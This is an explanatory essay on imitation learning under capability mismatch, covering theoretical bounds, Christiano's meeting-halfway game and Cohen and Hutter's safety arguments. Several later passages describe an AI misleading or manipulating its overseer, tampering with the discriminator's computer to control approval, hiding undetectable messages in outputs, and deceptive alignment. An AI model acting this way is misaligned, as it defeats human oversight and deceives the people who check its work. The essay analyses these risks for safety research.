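Theorists have tried to establish what an imitator can achieve when it cannot fully match the demonstrator. One starting point is *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021). A moment is the average of a measurable quantity, such as speed or success rate. If the imitator matches the demonstrator on every moment in a class that includes the true objective, it performs equally well, even if nobody knows which quantity is the objective. The discriminator's task is to find the quantity whose average differs most between the two.

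Swamy and colleagues also show how small errors add up over an episode of T steps. If the remaining gap is ε per step, the loss in performance grows in proportion to:

- εT, if the discriminator compares the demonstrator's steps with steps from the imitator's own attempts;
- εT², if the imitator learns only from recordings;
- εHT, if the imitator can ask the demonstrator what to do in any situation, where H reflects how many steps the demonstrator needs to recover from a mistake.

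With 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, the first two quantities are 0.1 and 10. These results assume that the imitator can choose the demonstrator's policy, so every gap can reach zero.

The block-stacking robot can't close every gap, so it has to balance them. Suppose the discriminator can measure success, which counts 1, and slowness, which counts w for each slow success. When the robot fails more often than the person, the gap in success is t − 0.05 and the gap in slowness is w(1 − t). The larger of the two is smallest at

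t = (0.05 + w)/(1 + w).

If slowness might matter as much as success (w = 1), the robot fails in 52.5 percent of trials, because failing is its only way to avoid being slow. It fails in 21 percent with w = 0.2 and in 5 percent with w = 0. The guarantee still holds in a weaker form, since the robot's shortfall on either quantity is no larger than the gap it has minimized. But the quality of the imitation depends on someone ruling out objectives the owner doesn't have.

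### Guarantees based on the closest available imitator

Other results promise to do nearly as well as the best imitator in the available class, where "best" means closest to the demonstrator by some distance. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this for language models that learn to predict the next token. They use the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p(x) − √q(x))², between whole texts. The guarantee they look for has the form

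distance of the trained model ≤ C · (distance of the closest model) + sampling error.

If some setting of the model fits the data exactly, ordinary next-token training meets this standard at any length. If none does, C grows at least in proportion to the text's length. For example, the closest model might be at a squared distance of 0.0001, while training on texts of 1,000 tokens produces one at around 0.1. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that sums per-token losses can avoid this growth. A different estimator keeps C constant, but it requires a min-max search that they consider impractical.

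Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would not help with the block-stacking robot, because the closest available imitator in squared Hellinger distance is one that always fails. Its distance is 1.55, compared with 1.90 for a robot that fails in 5 percent of trials.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses distance to bound how far an imitator's performance can fall below the demonstrator's. Its STILE algorithm compares every pair of available policies and picks one close to the demonstrator. Leaving aside sampling error, the chosen policy's shortfall is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest value of Σ|p(x) − q(x)| among the available policies. In the block example that value is 1.9. For a single decision (γ = 0), the bound is therefore 5.7, which is uninformative because success rates can't differ by more than 1.

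Bounds like these have to allow for every possible objective, including ones that depend only on the difference between the imitator and the demonstrator. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) shows how pessimistic this can make them. It compares the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller model trained on its output, using competition mathematics problems. The lengths of the two models' answers alone gave a total variation of at least 30 percent, and the word "wait" appeared far more often in one model's answers than in the other's. Yet their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points. Like a robot that stacks slowly, the smaller model works differently from its demonstrator but usually still succeeds.

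### When the demonstrator can still teach

Zhang and colleagues therefore asked how well the student can perform the task itself. They first tested cases where the student could match the expert because the expert was the student's own starting model with further training. Supervised copying matched the expert on number puzzles and mathematics problems, and on-policy training with the expert's probabilities gave no further improvement.

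They prove a limit for the case where the student cannot match the expert, using a construction much like the block-stacking example. The expert usually takes a good action that the student lacks, and the student's only good action appears in one out of C demonstrations. Any method that learns only from demonstrations then needs a number of them roughly proportional to C. In Christiano's example, the person never stacks slowly, so no number of recordings could show that slow stacking counts as success.

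Asking the expert about the student's own attempts can overcome this limit. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the student writes an answer and finds out how likely the expert was to give it. The student's performance is then at most (ε + δ)/α below that of the best available student. α measures how strongly the expert's probabilities follow the true goal, δ bounds how far the expert's other preferences can mislead the student, and ε measures how far training stopped short of its optimum.

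Such preferences do no harm if the student can't act on them. For example, an expert may prefer short solutions, but if a weaker student can solve the problems only with long ones, that preference won't help it choose between good and bad solutions.

The bound also explains why a strong expert can be a poor teacher. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model with two different teachers. Its accuracy on competition problems rose from 25.0 to 32.8 percent with one teacher, but only to 27.1 percent with the other. Their estimate of the bound was lower for the teacher that produced the larger gain. The bound doesn't help with the blocks, because the person's probabilities are 5 percent for failing and zero for stacking slowly, which ranks the worse outcome higher.

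Tasks with many steps are harder still. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an expert who can state the value of any action in any situation. Access to this expert doesn't improve the statistical guarantees if the expert's policy isn't among those the learner can choose. Such advice can mislead partly because it assumes the expert will also choose the later actions, which the learner may be unable to match. This result is consistent with that of Zhang and colleagues, who study single decisions and assume that the expert's probabilities are informative.

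Espinosa-Dice and colleagues accept that some such assumption is necessary and look for a practical method. Earlier work had sped up adversarial imitation by starting the learner at points along the expert's path. They point out that a humanoid trained this way might learn to finish a backflip from halfway but never reach that point on its own. Their algorithm, GUITAR, can also start training from points in recordings of weaker behavior that the learner can reproduce.

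For an episode of H steps, GUITAR's performance gap is at most H times a fixed error, plus terms that shrink with more training. The fixed error is how much better the best conceivable action can be than the best available one, under any reward in a chosen class. In the block example, this error is 0 if only success counts, and 1 if the class includes a reward for fast success alone.

The researchers tested GUITAR on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a barrier across the expert's route. Of the methods that involved practice in the maze, only GUITAR learned another way to the goal. But its starting points came from the best policy the robot could follow, so the researchers had in effect already solved the task. For the block-stacking robot, the equivalent starting points would come from a recording of the blocks being stacked slowly but successfully.

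### Dropping the demonstrations a robot can't follow

A robot can also work out for itself which demonstrations it can imitate. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) train a network to reconstruct movements the robot has already made. If the network reconstructs a demonstrated movement badly, the robot has probably never done anything like it, and the movement gets a low weight w(x) in the discriminator's loss. The weights rise as the robot gains experience.

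With these weights, the best absolute discriminator becomes w(x)p(x)/(w(x)p(x) + q(x)), so the robot imitates a reweighted set of demonstrations. In a simple test, a point had to move to a goal without exceeding a speed limit, and half of the demonstrations were too fast. The point reached the goal in 15 percent of trials with ordinary adversarial imitation and in 90 percent with the weights. When three of five demonstrated routes were too fast, the weights raised success from 50 to 100 percent.

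Takebayashi and colleagues then used demonstrations of people reaching for an object and picking it up, some too fast or too steeply tilted for the robot. A real four-legged robot trained with the weights succeeded in 70 to 80 percent of trials, depending on where the object was. When trained without the weights, it succeeded in 10 to 20 percent. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the gap appeared at every position.

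The method works only if the demonstrations include some successes that the robot can follow. In the block example, it would give all the fast successes a weight near zero, leaving only the failures, so the robot would again learn to fail.

### Maximizing a score, and what it costs

Christiano's fallback is maximization. The robot could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that outcome, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Or a rater could score how well each action reproduces the intended behavior, and the robot could choose the action with the highest expected score. If stacked blocks score 1 and a collapse scores 0, the robot stacks slowly every time, which none of the imitation objectives above led it to do.

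A small amount of maximization may be enough. Suppose the robot maximizes its success rate minus λ times the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t = 0.05/(e^(2/λ) − 1).

With λ = 1, the robot fails in 0.8 percent of trials, and with λ = 10, it fails in 23 percent. When λ is above about 41, it always fails. AMP combines a style reward with a task reward in a similar way. Multiplying the two rewards, as Damani and colleagues do with their program tests, would not work for the blocks. A failure would get no reward because it doesn't pass the test, and a slow success would get none because an ideal discriminator gives it zero probability of being human.

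The cost of maximization is that the robot looks for whatever scores highest, which may not be what the rater meant to reward. In *In defense of maximization*, also on Arbital, Christiano imagines a system whose overseer reviews a small share of its proposed actions before it takes them. The system always proposes the action that the overseer would approve of most. He lists three ways this could go wrong:

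- The action may mislead the overseer into expecting impossibly good results.
- The argument for it may exploit human weaknesses instead of making an honest case.
- In an extreme case, merely viewing the proposal might compromise the overseer's computer and give the system control of the approval signal.

If a rater who watches the blocks through a single camera approves 99 percent of leaning piles that only look stacked and 98 percent of real stacks, a robot that maximizes approval will build leaning piles. A robot that imitates a person has no such incentive, because the person never builds them. Much weaker systems already exploit fixed rewards, as GAD's imitator did when its discriminator was frozen.

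Christiano thought these problems probably weren't fatal, and he proposed several safeguards. The overseer should approve actions rather than consequences, which leaves the system less room to exploit mistakes. Other AI systems of similar ability could point out misunderstandings or argue for alternatives, and slightly weaker ones could look for flaws in the approval process beforehand. The system's internal reasoning could also require approval, so that it doesn't search for ways to deceive the overseer. He offered these as plausible arguments, without experiments, and still saw room for improvement. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposed a compromise in which the person adapts to what the machine can do.

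## Letting the human move toward the machine: Christiano's meeting halfway

The block-stacking robot goes wrong because it can't stack blocks successfully in any of the ways the person does. The remedies so far changed the robot's objective, the discriminator's input or the choice of demonstrations. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, Christiano proposed changing the person's behavior too, by having the person look for a way to do the task that the machine can copy. He hoped this would keep the main attraction of imitation, that the machine does nothing its user would find unacceptable, while letting it use a method within its abilities.

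### Three players

The proposal is a game built around some task, such as writing an explanation of a given quality. Nobody has to define success formally.

- Hugh, a person, always completes the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
- Arthur, an AI system, is the imitator. It has no information about the task, and its only reward is for making its work look like Hugh's.
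- Eva, another AI system, is the discriminator and has to tell whose work is whose.

In meeting halfway, the human, Hugh, tries to pass for the machine, unlike the human in a Turing test, who tries to seem human. Ordinary adversarial imitation is the same game as meeting halfway, except that Hugh never adapts.

Involving a person in every decision would take too much labor, so Christiano also describes a version for everyday use. Arthur proposes an action x, which usually goes ahead. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, the process pauses before x takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing x, can question Eva about how it will judge, and then produces his own action x′. Eva receives both actions and has to say which one is Hugh's. If Eva is right, it gets 1 and Arthur gets −1; if Eva is wrong, the payoffs are reversed.

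In this version, Eva is a pairwise discriminator like RARO's, which reads both samples together. If Eva is right with probability h, Arthur's average payoff is 1 − 2h, which is zero when Eva can only guess. Arthur chooses every action to maximize the payoff it would get if it were checked, so rare checks can shape all of its behavior.

### When Arthur learns the task

Christiano's result says that Arthur learns the task unless Eva can learn to split the ways of doing it into two sets, H and A, such that

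- Hugh can't learn to do the task by any method in A, and
- Arthur can't learn to do it by any method in H.

The argument runs backwards from failure.

1. Suppose the game has reached equilibrium and Arthur still fails at the task.
2. Hugh always succeeds, and Eva can tell success from failure. Eva can therefore tell Hugh from Arthur.
3. Eva's classifier labels every way of doing the task as Hugh's or Arthur's. These labels define H and A.
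4. If Arthur could learn a method in H, it would use that method to pass for Hugh. If Hugh could learn a method in A, he would use it to pass for Arthur. At equilibrium, neither can.

So whenever Arthur fails, a split of this kind exists. If Eva can't learn one, Arthur must succeed.

Christiano calls what Hugh and Arthur can do in the same way their "intersection", and it can be surprisingly small. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving, although both of them can move. Eva puts walking in H and crawling in A, and neither player can move the way the other does.

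The argument depends heavily on the assumption that Eva can recognize failure. Suppose Arthur fails in a share f of its attempts and Hugh never does. By recognizing failures, Eva can be right with probability at least ½ + f/2, whether it judges single attempts or pairs. If the best possible Eva is right 52 percent of the time, Arthur fails in at most 4 percent of attempts. But if Eva can't tell a leaning pile of blocks from a stable one, Arthur can build leaning piles and still win half of its rounds.

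Equilibrium is also a strong assumption, because it requires that neither player could learn a better method, not just that training has stopped making progress.

### The blocks, stacked slowly

In the block example, the person can deliberately take ten seconds instead of three. The demonstrations then contain 95 percent slow successes and 5 percent failures. The robot can produce both, so an exact match is possible. A robot that achieves it stacks slowly in 95 percent of trials. Every measure of the gap is then zero, and neither kind of discriminator can do better than guessing.

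Slowing down in some trials already helps. Suppose the person stacks slowly in a share s of the successful trials. Using the notation of the earlier calculation, the part of an f-divergence that depends on the robot's failure rate t is

(1 − t) f(0.95s/(1 − t)) + t f(0.05/t).

Because f is convex, this is never less than f(0.95s + 0.05), and it reaches that value when the two density ratios are equal, at

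t = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95s).

| Share of successes the person stacks slowly | Robot's best failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

The remaining 5 percent comes from the person's own failures, which break the rule that Hugh always succeeds. Leaving the failed trials out of the demonstrations restores the rule, and a perfect imitator then stacks slowly every time, as Christiano wanted in the original example.

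Hugh and Arthur still have to find this common method, and it matters whether Eva judges single trials or pairs. Suppose Hugh always stacks quickly and Arthur always fails. If Eva labels single trials, it has to attribute slow stacking to one of them. Arthur gains by switching to slow stacking if Eva labels it as Hugh's, and Hugh gains by switching if Eva labels it as Arthur's. After Eva's next update, the other player has a reason to switch too, and both end up stacking slowly.

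Hugh and Arthur can get stuck if Eva only judges which of them is human. Suppose Hugh stacks fast, Arthur's stack collapses, and Eva ranks a fast stack as most human, a slow stack next and a collapse last. If only Arthur switches to slow stacking, Hugh's fast stack still looks more human. If only Hugh switches, his slow stack still looks more human than Arthur's collapse. Eva identifies both players correctly either way, so neither gains by switching alone. Rewarding the players according to the difference between Eva's scores would solve this, because each switch narrows the difference. Hugh could also solve it by studying Eva's model and slowing down before this brings him any reward.

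### The link to apprenticeship learning

The game closely resembles apprenticeship learning, an algorithm that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano matches the expert demonstrator to Hugh, the reinforcement learner to Arthur, and the classifier that separates the expert from every policy the learner has tried so far to Eva. The learner then looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's, and the cycle repeats.

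Abbeel and Ng called the classifier a reward function but stressed that it need not be the reward anyone cares about. For simplicity, they also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can maximize any such sum as well as the expert can. The second assumption guarantees that a policy indistinguishable from the expert's exists, and Christiano was interested in what happens without it.

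His example is a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. Eva may learn the rule that a player who collects a star is human. An agent trained on this rule may chase stars it never reaches and end with very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score. Under Christiano's proposal, the person inspects Eva's classifier, notices the rule and stops collecting stars. Eva then has to find another difference, and the process repeats. If the classifier only weighs features, the person may be able to read the rule from the weights.

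The comparison also explains why Eva should learn from all of Arthur's past strategies. If Eva responds only to the latest one, the two can cycle indefinitely. Christiano suggests training against every earlier strategy with equal weight and rewarding unpredictability. Ma and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both store earlier answers, which matches the first half of this advice.

Hugh and Arthur form a team against Eva, and Christiano argues that in such a game it doesn't matter which side moves first. Eva can therefore commit to a model before Hugh gives his demonstration. This makes Hugh's task easier because he has to understand only that model, rather than everything Eva might learn.

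Christiano points out that researchers already do something similar informally, by choosing tasks that current systems can perform and demonstrating them in ways those systems can copy. *PDM* automated part of this by having a simulated robot turn human movements into demonstrations that another robot with the same body could follow.

### Bootstrapping from a weak result

Christiano accepts that the intersection may be much weaker than either Hugh or Arthur. But if the two have no common method, he argues, Arthur arguably can't do the task in a humanlike way, so no better result of this kind is available. To go further, he relies on bootstrapping, in which people use AI systems to produce the demonstrations for the next system. In *Against mimicry*, also on Arbital, he gives the example of a person directing an AI that handles basic motions through a complex task. A second AI learns from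 the result how to string the motions together.

This can enlarge the intersection of what Hugh and Arthur can do. If Hugh can't crawl but can steer a crawling robot by remote control, he can demonstrate crawling, and Eva can no longer use it to tell him from Arthur. In the video game, Hugh might control an avatar with instructions such as "move to point X", so that his routes look less distinctively human. Or an optimization algorithm could search for a route close to Hugh's that Eva takes for Arthur's.

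Christiano suspected that this approach could make full use of AI systems' abilities, but he called this a big open question. He was less confident that bootstrapping would work here than in his scheme based on human approval. Each round also gives the demonstrator new abilities through AI assistance, and the next imitator may be unable to match them.

### Understanding the judge, and influencing it

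Hugh can adapt only if he can find out what gives him away. Christiano lists three possibilities: detailed feedback that lets Hugh learn by trial and error, a model that people can inspect, or an Eva that explains its judgments. The third is easier to try now that language models can serve as discriminators. RARO's discriminator, for example, already reasons in text before each verdict. But an explanation helps Hugh only if it describes what determined the verdict. Christiano also expected that Hugh might need extensive help from AI assistants.

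A different objection is that Arthur's reward is Eva's verdict, so a capable Arthur has an incentive to influence the verdict by any means that work, including ones unrelated to resembling Hugh. It might find an output that exploits a flaw in Eva's network, or an action that tampers with the computer Eva runs on.

Christiano's main reply is that no part of the system optimizes for consequences in the outside world. Arthur and Eva optimize only for the result of a guessing game, and Hugh makes all the decisions about how to do the task. If Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it can also attribute that action to Arthur, because Hugh would hardly ever take one. Arthur then has an incentive to avoid such actions, and the system can reject anything that Eva classifies as probably Arthur's.

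The pause before x takes effect also helps, because x can't change the world before Eva has judged it. But Eva still has to read x, so an output designed to corrupt Eva's judgment could succeed. The reply also depends on Arthur maximizing only the current round's payoff. If training produced an Arthur that also valued later payoffs, it could use an unchecked action now to influence Eva's future verdicts.

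An imitator can also differ from people in ways that no available judge detects. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes an imitator that produces photos of cat drawings with hidden messages in them. A discriminator that can't find the messages can't penalize them. The essay compares adversarial training with "retrodiction", in which the imitator outputs a probability distribution and is scored by the log probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If the imitator gives half of its probability to pictures with hidden messages, ordinary pictures get at most half as much probability as they should, so the loss rises by at least log 2, or 0.69, even if nobody knows the messages exist.

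Retrodiction has drawbacks. An efficient way to imitate a person doesn't guarantee an efficient way to calculate these probabilities. It is also hard to tell from the score alone when an imitator is doing badly. By contrast, if people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, a discriminator can expose this by checking the solutions.

### Does good imitation make a system safe?

In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced supervised learner trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and easy to tell from a person. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it will probably not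 do this.

The historical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Nobody has taken control of humanity, but nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what someone with that power would choose. The argument depends more on the claim that very few people would accept extinction, which doesn't assume they lack the power to cause it.

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano expects most realistic systems to be unable to match people exactly in any rich domain, whereas Cohen and Hutter consider a learner advanced enough to imitate well. Christiano warns that imitation doesn't guarantee that a system will do only what its user would do. He adds that such a guarantee isn't even desirable, because the robot should stack blocks slowly and the person never does. Cohen and Hutter claim only that one extreme outcome is improbable. Both claims can be true, since a robot that knocks over every pile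 of blocks imitates badly but doesn't threaten humanity.

Cohen and Hutter disagree with an argument that Christiano made in 2016. He argued that a powerful predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that its data comes from intelligent beings who broadcast humanlike behavior and plan to insert a well-timed mistake that serves their own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings add nothing to the explanation, because they would have to pick our world from some collection of worlds, and it is simpler to suppose that the data came from that collection directly. They say Christiano considers his argument possibly, but not probably, correct for future systems.

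A supervised imitator can also match human behavior well on average and still, in rare cases, do something no person would do. If it does so with probability δ, its loss rises by only −log(1 − δ), or about δ when δ is small. A flaw that appears once in a million decisions adds about a millionth to the loss, yet it would appear about a thousand times in a billion decisions.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, address this with an imitator that asks the human demonstrator to act when it is uncertain. These requests quickly become rarer. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the paper gives a formal upper bound on its probability under the imitator. This comes close to the guarantee Christiano found missing, but the imitator has to be able to represent the demonstrator's behavior and carry it out, which the block-stacking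 robot can't do.

### Imitators trained against a discriminator

Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't directly cover Arthur. They write about supervised learning and contrast it with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term. They consider such agents dangerous because these agents learn to be as competent as possible, not as human as possible. Arthur falls between the two because it learns to be humanlike by maximizing a reward.

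Their basic observation partly applies here. Arthur also aims to be indistinguishable from a person, and any working discriminator could recognize an attempt to take over the world. But an imitator that gained control of the discriminator would no longer be penalized for being recognizable.

Some of their rebuttals depend more heavily on supervised learning. In one of the six arguments they reject, a subroutine directs the predictor's attention and seizes control of the world to make the predictions more accurate. They reply that nothing after a prediction is complete matters to the subroutine's goal, so it can work with a simple model of the computation it belongs to and doesn't need to model how its choices affect the planet. Arthur's reward, in contrast, comes after its output and depends on how that output affects Eva, so modeling those effects would help Arthur get more reward. In control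 tasks such as GAIL's, the reward also depends on the consequences of each action over many later steps.

Another of the six arguments is that a system could be deceptively aligned, behaving well during training to protect a goal it will pursue later. Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples were reinforcement learners, and that a conclusion about one algorithm needn't hold for another. By the same standard, their case for supervised imitators provides little evidence about adversarial ones. None of this shows that adversarial imitators are dangerous. Current discriminators mostly score short recordings or single answers, so an imitator has little opportunity to affect them except through those recordings or answers.

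Using a safe imitator to restrain a reinforcement learner may not work either. Many methods, including GAD, penalize the learner for moving away from a reference model, usually with a KL divergence. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail when the reference is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy rather than the policy itself. Suppose a trusted person would carry out some harmful plan with probability 10⁻¹². If the reference were the person, a learner that always carried out the plan would incur a penalty of log 10¹², or 27.6. But a predictor unsure how the person would act in an unfamiliar situation might give the plan a probability of one in 1,000. The penalty would then be only 6.9, so a smaller reward would outweigh it.

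For some physical risks, a separate mechanism can guarantee safety. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* adds a layer that maps every action the imitator proposes into a set of safe actions. To find that set, the method checks whether each action in a sample would leave a fallback maneuver that is safe in the worst case, then extends the result to similar actions. The imitator still learns from a discriminator, but its safety doesn't depend on the discriminator. This requires a definition of safety that a computer can check, which exists for collisions but not for most of what a person would refuse to do.

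Meeting halfway can make a close match possible, which removes one obstacle to Cohen and Hutter's argument, but it trains Arthur in a way their argument doesn't cover. One could instead use two separate stages. Hugh would play the game until he found a method that Arthur could follow, and a new imitator would then learn from his final demonstrations by supervised copying, without Eva. With the blocks, those demonstrations would all show slow stacking, which the robot can reproduce exactly. On longer tasks, supervised copying would bring back compounding errors, and Hugh would also have to demonstrate how to recover from the imitator's mistakes.
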